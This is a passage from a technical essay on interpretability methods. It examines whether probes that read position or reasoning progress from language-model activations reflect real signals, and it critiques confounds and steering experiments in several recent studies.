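Random tokens remove this cue, so a probe that still works on them must be reading something else. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because random tokens are unlike the model's training data and may disturb the activations in other ways. Earlier results suggest that some position signals persist on random tokens. For instance, BLOOM's position vectors kept about the same rank.

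A less disruptive method keeps the text natural but trains the probe only on 1,000-token windows that start at random places in much longer documents. A token's index in the window then no longer depends on how far into the document it comes, so the probe gains almost nothing from recognising openings and closings. A small cue remains when a window starts mid-sentence, because the missing start of the sentence makes the window's first few tokens recognisable.

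### Moving the same passage to different offsets

In natural documents, closing passages always come late in the input, so wording and token index predict the same answer. The experimenter can separate the two by moving passages.

One test uses passages made of the first 100 and the last 100 tokens of 1,000-token documents. It places each passage either at the start of the input or after 900 tokens of filler from the middles of unrelated documents. Two further inputs keep the closing passage in its own document, with and without filler in front. The table shows the average output expected from a position-index probe over the passage's 100 tokens, depending on what information the probe reads from the residual stream.

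| Input | All tokens so far | Wording of the passage | Tokens of this document so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening passage at the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Opening passage after filler | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| Closing passage at the start | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Closing passage after filler | 950 | 950 | 50 |
| Closing passage in its own document | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Filler, then the whole document | 1,850 | 950 | 950 |

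An ordinary test set contains only the opening passage at the start and the closing passage in its own document. All three explanations predict the same output for these passages. The last column describes a count that restarts with each new document. Such a count is plausible because some latents in Gemma 2 2B restart with each paragraph or sentence.

For a progress probe, the most useful comparison is between the whole document with and without filler. The filler adds 900 to the index but leaves every token equally far through its document. A probe that tracks the document should keep its output at about 95%, while a probe that counts tokens should raise it. (If all the training texts had 1,000 tokens, an index of 1,850 is outside the fitted range, so the size of the rise means little.)

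Real probes may combine cues. Suppose a probe outputs 680 for the opening passage after filler and 320 for the closing passage at the start. Moving a passage by 900 tokens then raises the output by 630, and changing its wording raises it by 270. The index therefore accounts for 70% of the full rise of 900 in ordinary documents, and the wording accounts for 30%. If the two effects add, the output for the closing passage after filler should be 950.

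Filler also adds text that the passage's tokens can attend to, which could change their activations for reasons unrelated to position. Averaging over several kinds of filler reduces this problem.

With learned position vectors, the experimenter can change the position numbers without adding any text. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) started the numbering of sentences later than usual and found that models became noticeably worse at a range of tasks. If a probe's output follows the shifted numbers, the probe is reading the position vectors, but an erratic output could simply reflect this disruption to the model. The method doesn't work for RoPE, because the shift leaves all distances between tokens unchanged, so the experimenter has to add text to move a passage.

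### Slow drift

Anything that changes slowly over a text is correlated with position within that text. The simplest example is a random walk:

h_t = h_{t−1} + ξ_t

Each step ξ_t is a random vector with mean zero, so no part of the process counts tokens. A path made of such steps keeps crossing itself in two dimensions but hardly ever does in thousands, because each new step is nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones.

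In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what principal component analysis finds in a random walk with n steps of length 1 and many more dimensions than steps.

1. The dot product of h_s and h_t is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. These values form an n-by-n table.
2. The principal components correspond to patterns over the sequence that the table merely rescales, and the scaling factor gives each component's variance.
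3. The inverse of the table is simple. At each position, it doubles the pattern's value and subtracts the values at the two neighbouring positions (with a small correction at the end of the walk).
4. Applied to the wave cos(πkt/n), this returns the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), which is about π²k²/n² in a long walk.
5. The table itself therefore multiplies the wave by about n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

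The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. (The paper's text gives a total of about 80% for the first two, but its formula gives 76%.) In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the components closely matched the predicted waves.

The first component is half a cosine wave, which changes in one direction from one end of the sequence to the other. As in the half-circle example, it predicts position with an R² of 0.985. An experimenter who examines a single sequence could therefore find an almost perfect position signal in pure noise.

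Plotting a random walk's first principal component against its second gives a smooth arc, which is easy to mistake for a meaningful shape. A forum post titled *the purposeful drunkard* demonstrates this by increasing the number of dimensions. In 5 dimensions the plotted path looks random, but in 500 it seems to head toward a clear destination. The post treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. This includes a residual stream followed from layer to layer, since each layer adds to what is already there.

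Random walks are only one source of such waves. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that principal component analysis also produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but occur at slightly different times, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Any smooth change would produce the low-frequency waves in position mean vectors, so they are weak evidence that a model encodes position as waves. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, the interventions are much better evidence than the shape of the curve.

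#### Drift within one sequence and across sequences

Testing on new sequences exposes drift specific to each text, which testing on held-out tokens from the same sequence can miss. A probe fitted on every second token of a 1,000-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions predicts the positions of the tokens in between almost exactly.

The probe's output stays near zero on a second, independent walk from the same starting point, because that walk's steps are nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. Even at the end of the walk, the output is typically only about 10 away from zero, while the true position is 1,000. R² is about −3. Fitting the probe on many independent walks doesn't help, because the best weights shrink towards zero and the probe predicts the average position everywhere.

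The result changes if the walks share some drift. Suppose every step in every sequence also includes the same small vector, 1% as long as the random step. Along this vector, the shared parts add up while the random parts mostly cancel. A probe trained on enough sequences to find this direction reaches an R² of about 0.99 on new sequences. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the first principal component of a long walk also picks out such a constant drift.

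Position is then linearly readable by any reasonable definition, but we can't tell why from the score. The shared drift could come from the positional encoding, the causal mask or the way texts usually develop. Tests with random tokens and moved passages can separate these sources.

A nonlinear probe can succeed even without shared drift. In every walk, the squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to t, and a network with a hidden layer can learn to estimate that squared distance. This works only while the distance keeps growing. If each step also pulls the state 1% of the way back to the starting point, the distance levels off at about 7 step lengths, which a walk without this pull reaches after about 50 steps.

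Averaging over texts makes private drift smaller but doesn't change its shape, because the average of many independent random walks is a random walk with shorter steps. To check that position mean vectors reflect something the texts share, the experimenter can split the set of texts in half and compute the vectors separately on each half. The vectors will agree only to the extent that they reflect something shared, because the private drift left in one half is independent of the drift left in the other.

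Labels other than position carry the same danger. *Nonsense Correlations in Neuroscience* (2020) describes a simulated variable that switches back and forth during an experiment, independently of the neural activity. A decoder can still predict it accurately, because some neurons happen to change their firing rate near the switches. A probe for phases of reasoning has this problem if the data consist of a few long traces, which may contain thousands of tokens but only a handful of phase changes.

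Shuffling the tokens in time is too weak a control for drift. A comment under *the purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the principal components with those of shuffled data, but a pure random walk would also pass that test, because shuffling destroys its smoothness. A better control pairs each sequence's activations, in their original order, with the labels of another sequence. This works for labels whose timing differs between texts, but not for the position index, since token 50 has the label 50 in every text.

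### Texts of similar length

If text lengths vary little, a token count is almost as good as a measure of progress. Let L be the mean length and c the standard deviation of the lengths divided by L. A simple predictor estimates progress as t/L and the remaining count as L − t. If every text contributes the same number of evenly spread tokens, the two scores are

R² for progress = 1 − 4c²

R² for the remaining count = 1 − 12c²/(1 + 4c²)

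The first formula holds because the error at progress u is u(T/L − 1), which has a mean square of c²/3, and progress has a variance of 1/12.

| Spread of lengths, c | R², progress | R², remaining count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Shi and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same prompt typically vary in length by about 15%. A probe could therefore predict progress through such answers with an R² of 0.91 by counting tokens and dividing by the prompt's usual answer length.

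The test scores the probe only at token indices that short and long texts share, so it needs texts that differ enough in length. With a mean length of 1,000 tokens and a spread of 10%, true progress at token 500 varies by only about 5 percentage points, which leaves little variation for a probe to detect. The experimenter should therefore sample equally from several ranges of length. Cutting long texts short would not help, because the causal mask leaves the activations at the remaining tokens unchanged.

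### Position as a confound in other probes

A probe trained to read another property can also score well by picking up position. Two studies of reasoning traces tested their probes for this.

#### Detecting redundant reasoning

Reasoning models often keep checking and repeating their work after finding the right answer, which researchers call overthinking. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal when this begins. They took 61 responses that one reasoning model had written to mathematics problems and ran them through another model, Qwen3-8B. From each response, they collected the 20 tokens before the end of the first correct solution and the 20 after it. They then tested whether a linear probe on layer 32 could tell the two groups apart in responses it had not seen.

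| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position features only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states, position regressed out | 86.4% |
| Hidden states, groups matched by position | 86.1% |
| Hidden states, boundaries from other responses | 48.5% |
| Single words and word pairs | 63.4% |
| Hidden states, wording regressed out | 84.6% |

The position features were the token index, the response length, and the index divided by the length. To regress position out, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression on the training responses to predict the hidden states from these features, then subtracted its predictions from the hidden states of both the training and test responses. For the matched version, they grouped tokens by relative position and drew the same number from each side of the boundary in each group.

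These position controls are weaker evidence than they seem. Tokens from the two sides of a boundary are on average only 20 tokens apart, in responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so position could hardly have separated them anyway. Using adjacent windows rules position out, and the controls confirm this.

Regressing position out would also be less reliable in a study without adjacent windows. A linear regression removes only what varies linearly with its features. If the stream encodes sin(πu), where u is relative position, regressing out u leaves that component intact because the two are uncorrelated, so a probe could still read the distance from the middle of the response. Subtracting the average hidden state at each position also removes nonlinear components like this one.

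Borrowing boundaries from other responses is a good test for drift. If the activations merely drifted, the probe would separate earlier from later tokens around any point, but its accuracy fell to chance at the borrowed boundaries. Wording is a more serious alternative explanation, since solutions end in standard phrases. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared correct with incorrect solution endings, which use similar phrases. The original probe's average score was 0.80 after correct solutions and 0.36 after incorrect ones. The evidence on incorrect solutions is limited, because even the larger pool of 725 endings used for a follow-up probe included only 29 incorrect ones.

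The confound returned when they trained a full detector on whole responses, where overthinking always comes late. In 273 of the 284 training responses the first attempt was correct, so the detector could learn to flag every later attempt. Its scores still distinguished later attempts from first ones with an AUROC of 0.78 after they regressed out token position. Adding training examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a correct one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. On 15 natural responses that recovered from a wrong first attempt, the share that the detector cut off too early fell from 67% to 13%.

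#### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step after which an incorrect trace is unlikely to recover. They divided traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled continuations from many of them. The failing step is the first tested step from which at most 10% of continuations reach a correct answer, provided the rate also stays at or below 10% for every later tested step.

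Failing steps usually come late, with a median position 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The baseline therefore picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length, without using the hidden states. On 2,289 new traces from the 4B model, this length rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A transformer trained to find the failing step from the hidden states scored 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, another probe scored 42.9% and the rule scored 50.3%.

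A step's relative position also outperformed a training-free score that measures how far the step's hidden state lies from those of correct traces for the same problem. In the larger of the two 4B datasets, this distance separated failing steps from others with an AUROC of 0.55, while relative position alone reached 0.69. For the 8B model, the AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.74.

A third comparison matched steps by position. Subhnil and colleagues used another probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its prediction was lower at failing steps than elsewhere in the same trace, by 2.1 percentage points for the 4B model and 3.5 for the 8B model. When failing steps were compared only with steps at a similar relative position, the difference shrank to 0.2 points for the 4B model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.5 points for the 8B model. Most of the original difference therefore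 came from an ordinary trend along the trace, which would have looked like a response to the error without the matching.

They also decided in advance that a probe's advantage would count only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 above that of the best baseline without hidden states. The probe for correct answers reached 0.81 for both models, but a classifier using text features, such as the number of sentences and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the required 0.05.

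The probes' failure to beat the length rule does not prove that the hidden states lack the information. The labels are based on 4 to 16 continuations per tested step, and a technical error often made the probes read a step's hidden state too early. Averaging five of the 4B probes did beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting, but the gain under the other was not distinguishable from zero.

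## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can pass every control in the previous section and still read a signal that has no effect on the model's output. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens can add a 1/t signal to the residual stream as a by-product, even if no later layer responds to it. To find out whether the model uses a signal, the experimenter has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

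### Four interventions, from weakest to strongest

Let w be the weights of a one-dimensional probe fitted at some layer, and ‖w‖ its length. Each test changes the residual stream h at that layer while the model runs, and the later layers compute as usual.

1. Steering adds αw/‖w‖ to the stream, where α sets the size of the push. The probe's output rises by α‖w‖.
2. A random-direction control repeats the steering with pushes of the same length α in random directions.
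3. Removal replaces h with h − ((w·h + b − m)/‖w‖²)w, where m is the probe's average output. The probe then outputs m at every token.
4. A swap takes streams h_A and h_B from two runs and replaces h_A with h_A + ((w·h_B − w·h_A)/‖w‖²)w. The probe then gives run B's output in run A, while everything at right angles to w stays as it was.

Steering alone is weak evidence that the model uses the signal, because a large push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Output length is especially easy to disturb, since a disrupted model may repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. The push can also move the residual stream to values that never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

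Random directions test whether the size of the push explains the effect. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, so a push of the same size moves the probe's output only 1/64 as far. If random pushes change the length just as much, the effect isn't specific to the probe's direction. With 19 random directions, w would have the largest effect by chance 1 time in 20. The direction of a probe for an unrelated quantity is a stricter comparison, because a random direction may mostly affect coordinates that the later layers hardly respond to.

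Removing the signal tests whether ordinary runs depend on it, but a null result is hard to interpret because some of the signal may survive the removal. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe x₁ − x₂ recovers position exactly, yet a new probe still reaches an R² of 0.19 after the experimenter removes that direction. Removing the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues instead would leave nothing for a linear probe to find in that example. The experimenter should therefore fit new probes after the removal, including at later layers, which may compute position again.

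Swapping the remaining-token count between runs tests the most specific prediction. Suppose run A has about 300 tokens left. If the model uses this count, copying in the count from a run with 50 tokens left should make run A end sooner, while copying it from another run with 300 left should change little. The closest example is the line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which replaced one character count with another in a six-dimensional subspace.

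Because response length varies between samples, each condition needs many continuations. If lengths have a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, 72 continuations per condition give a standard error of 25 tokens for the difference. A change of 50 tokens would then be two standard errors, which is barely enough to detect.

### Shifting a progress vector in reasoning models

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, steered two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both models write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer, so the thinking phase has an exact start and end. The researchers labelled each token in this phase with how far through the phase it came, as a fraction.

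To fit the probe, they took 30 problems from each of two mathematics datasets, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and had each model write five responses per problem. They split the responses 80/20, keeping all responses to a problem on the same side. They then fit a linear regression to predict progress from the last hidden layer, and they call its weights θ the thinking progress vector.

They plot the mean squared errors and describe them as low. But on a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of only 0.083. They do not compare the probe with a constant guess or a token count. A two-layer nonlinear network did no better than the linear probe. A recurrent network, which processes the hidden states in order and keeps a memory, had a lower error on both datasets. Such a network can count tokens itself, so its lower error does not mean that a single state contains more information.

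The predictions change with what the model writes. They fell most at words such as "again", "hmm" and "wait", and rose at "right", "so" and "okay". In one response, predicted progress dropped at token 665, where the model began solving the problem again by another method. These changes may reflect the words themselves, as may the jumps at "Wait" in the remaining-count probe.

#### Effects on accuracy and length

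Eisenstadt and colleagues intervened by adding αθ to the hidden state after the last attention layer, which raises predicted progress by α‖θ‖². They tested values of α from 5 to 100 and compared steering with no intervention and with a prompt that asks for concise working.

The table gives the results for the 32B model on 420 MATH-500 problems. Each cell shows correct and wrong answers within the token limit, and the model gave no answer to the remaining problems.

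| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36 correct, 2 wrong | 154 correct, 2 wrong | 278 correct, 2 wrong |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 correct, 6 wrong | 201 correct, 12 wrong | 284 correct, 12 wrong |
| Concise prompt | 53 correct, 6 wrong | 211 correct, 3 wrong | 316 correct, 5 wrong |
| Both | 148 correct, 12 wrong | 256 correct, 34 wrong | 300 correct, 37 wrong |

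Steering helps most where the original model runs out of tokens. At 2,048 tokens, it adds 6 correct and 10 wrong answers to the original model's results. Combined with the concise prompt, it removes 16 correct answers and adds 32 wrong ones. The researchers write that the extra correct answers do not come with more errors. This is true of the error rate at 512 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens the share of wrong answers among those given rises from 1.3% to 5.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from answering earlier, with some loss of accuracy.

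For the 8B model on GSM8K with the concise prompt, steering at α = 100 apparently shortened some responses and kept others from ending. The average length fell from about 500 tokens to under 350. The number of responses that finished within 256 tokens rose from 13 to 70 out of 300, but the number that finished within 1,024 fell from 273 to 211. An average that leaves out unfinished responses would not show this drop.

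#### What a shift at the last layer can establish

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the progress vector is an "active control signal" in the model's computation. They report no results for random directions or negative values of α. A bigger problem is that they applied the shift at the last layer, where almost no computation remains that could use a progress estimate. They chose that layer so that the shift would affect only the next token and leave the stored attention values unchanged.

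A shift added after the final normalisation passes through essentially only the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary item, so it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each item's score, the same at every step. This alone could shorten the thinking phase, even if the model has no estimate of its progress. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of ending its thinking at each token, so that it continues for 1,000 more tokens on average. Adding 2 to the end marker's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and cuts the average to about 136 tokens.

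A direct control would raise the end marker's score and lower the scores of words such as "wait" by fixed amounts, without using θ. If this shortened the thinking phase as effectively, the steering result would provide little evidence about how the model tracks progress.

### Steering a remaining-count probe

Merzouk and colleagues applied their push earlier in the network, so later layers could respond to it. Their remaining-count probe reads all layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once. They took the probe's weights for one layer, w, and added αw/‖w‖ to that layer's residual stream at every token while the model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table gives the mean response length in tokens, with the share of responses that reached the 1,024-token limit in brackets.

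| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 (0%) | 318 (25.3%) | 111 (0%) |
| −8 | 22 (0%) | 58 (0.2%) | 155 (0%) |
| −4 | 145 (0.6%) | 166 (0%) | 213 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 232 (0.5%) | 230 (0.5%) | 227 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 202 (0.8%) | 798 (67.1%) | 240 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 862 (82.5%) | 1,023 (99.9%) | 283 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 1,024 (100%) | 1,024 (100%) | 741 (58.0%) |

At layer 24, response length rises steadily from 155 tokens at α = −8 to 283 at α = +8, compared with 227 without steering. Steering at the other layers has erratic effects. At layer 8, α = +4 shortens responses when it should lengthen them. At layer 16, two thirds of responses reach the length limit at α = +4, and α = −12, which should shorten responses, makes them longer than they are without steering. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of ±8 after seeing these results.

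The model may still use the remaining count at the layers where the results were erratic. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a push of 8 probably disturbs layer 8 more than layer 24. Also, when a probe reads all layers together, one layer's weights may mainly cancel noise in another, so they need not predict the remaining count by themselves. Fitting a separate probe at each layer and scaling the push to the stream's norm would avoid both problems.

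Merzouk and colleagues measured the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, but not whether the steered answers were correct. A typical token has a probability of 0.84 without steering and at least 0.73 at layer 24 within the chosen range. At layer 8 with α = −8, it is only 0.03, so the 22-token responses there are probably nonsense. The measure is less useful for long responses, because a model that repeats itself writes very predictable text. At layer 16 with α = +8, nearly all responses reach the length limit, yet their typical token probability is 0.76.

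Merzouk and colleagues also did not try random directions. They suggest that the symmetry at layer 24, where negative pushes shorten responses and positive pushes lengthen them, is consistent with an effect specific to the probe's direction. This is weak support, because a small push along any direction that affects the end marker's score will shorten responses with one sign and lengthen them with the other, and half of all random directions will have the expected sign. They accept that steering doesn't establish that the model uses the signal, and they list removing and swapping the natural signal as tests still to do.

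### The progress helix

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues make claims about both the signal's shape and its use. According to the abstract, the activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models follow a helix that completes exactly one revolution over a chain of reasoning. The researchers studied activations on GSM8K and an artificial arithmetic task, using principal component analysis and Fourier analysis, which splits a path into waves that complete k = 1, 2, 3 or more cycles. The k = 1 wave was the largest, and it grew from layer to layer.

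#### Would any smooth path look like this?

The abstract mentions no comparison with random paths, and the following calculation is not from the paper. The k = 1 wave in any path consists of a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle, so it goes round an ellipse exactly once. An analysis that singles out this wave will therefore always find one revolution, so the evidence has to come from how large the wave is compared with the others.

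The k = 1 wave is large even in pure noise. In a long random walk with many dimensions, it holds 61% of the variance and the k = 2 wave holds 15%, matching the shares that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived for the walk's first two principal components. The sine part has three times the variance of the cosine part, so the ellipse is about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. A straight line travelled at constant speed gives the same shares, but the ellipse collapses to a line segment. We should therefore expect a dominant k = 1 wave from almost any steady drift.

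The growth of the k = 1 wave across layers may also have an ordinary explanation. If the norm of the whole residual stream increases with depth, the wave's amplitude will usually increase too, so the useful measure is the wave's share of the total variance.

If the activations make one full revolution over the text, two principal components of similar size should each complete one cycle, a quarter of a cycle apart. A random walk has no such pair, since each of its components completes half a cycle more than the one before. A full circle alone would also limit a linear probe for position to an R² of 0.61. If a probe on the same activations does much better, the path must also move steadily along some other direction, as a helix does along its axis.

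#### The three interventions

An ordinary shape could still matter to the model, so the interventions are the more important part of the paper.

In one experiment, Rufail and colleagues replaced the natural path with an artificial helix that turns at constant speed. The models' reasoning collapsed, and the researchers infer that the same directions also carry information about numbers. The result shows that the models' reasoning depends on something in those directions, but that may be the information about numbers rather than progress.

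They also switched off the attention heads that contribute most to the k = 1 wave, and the responses became much longer. This could be because the model lost track of its progress. However, general damage can also lengthen responses, as with the push of −12 at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of other heads with outputs of similar size would help separate these explanations.

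The most direct test moved the activations along the helix at a different speed, set by a factor γ. This changed the length of the output, and accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85. This test comes closest to a swap because it aims to change how far along the path the model is. Two comparisons would make it convincing: γ = 1, which forces the activations onto the helix without changing the speed, and the same procedure in a random plane. The accuracy peak would also need testing on new problems, since the best of several settings tends to look better than it is.

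### When a readable quantity can be removed without harm

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* is a useful counterexample because the researchers know what their task requires. They trained small models with two layers, one head per layer and up to 64 dimensions on balanced bracket sequences. In the sequence ([{}]), the nesting depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, but it does not need the depth.

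A linear probe could still partly read the depth from the final layer's stream. The researchers also fitted probes on short sequences and tested them on long ones, and did the same for shallow and deep nesting.

| Test sequences | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the fitting data | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| At least 128 tokens, probe fitted on at most 64 | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Depth of at least 8, probe fitted on at most 4 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

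The models closed distant brackets correctly at least 99.4% of the time on all three sets, so only the probe failed. The paper attributes the negative R² to a change of scale and says that the probe still preserves the order of depths. The correlations suggest a more serious failure. On the longer sequences the correlation is only 0.18, so even the best new scale and offset would give an R² of 0.18², or about 0.03.

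#### What the models needed

The researchers then removed the directions the probes had found. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, the depth probe had an R² between 0.71 and 0.89, yet removing its directions left accuracy unchanged. The distance probe estimates how far apart two tokens are in the nesting structure. Removing eight directions it found lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. The random comparison was needed to show that removing eight of 64 directions usually does this much harm.

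When the researchers instead blocked attention from closing brackets to their matching opening brackets, accuracy on the harder tasks fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

These results do not rule out that the models use depth or distance. The researchers fitted their probes to the output of the last layer. If they also removed the directions there, attention had already found the matching bracket, so the test could measure only whether the final output depends on those directions. The accuracy measure also covers only the choice of closing bracket. Depth would be more useful for predicting that a bracket must close because the sequence has reached its maximum depth, and a test on those tokens might have found an effect.

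The paper's appendix contains evidence that the model uses the signal earlier, in attention. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value near 1. They conclude that attention probably uses this information. But they removed 8 to 32 of 64 directions and don't report what happens when the same number of random directions is removed. Removing random directions did considerable harm in other tests, so the drop may not be specific to the probes' directions.

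#### Alternative routes and trivial swaps

The researchers repeated the experiment with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. In three of four models, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both. Models trained on the same task can therefore rely on different layers, and removing a signal at one layer may have little effect because another layer supplies it.

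They also swapped activations between runs with correct and incorrect brackets. Copying the stream from before the second attention layer never restored the right answer, while copying it from after that layer always did. The paper points out that the second result was guaranteed, because the rest of the computation depends only on the copied stream, so the first result is the informative one.

The same problem would affect a careless test of a progress probe. Copying the whole stream at a late layer of a large model would transfer the other run's next word as well as its progress. The swap should therefore change only the component along the probe's direction, and do so early enough for later layers to respond.
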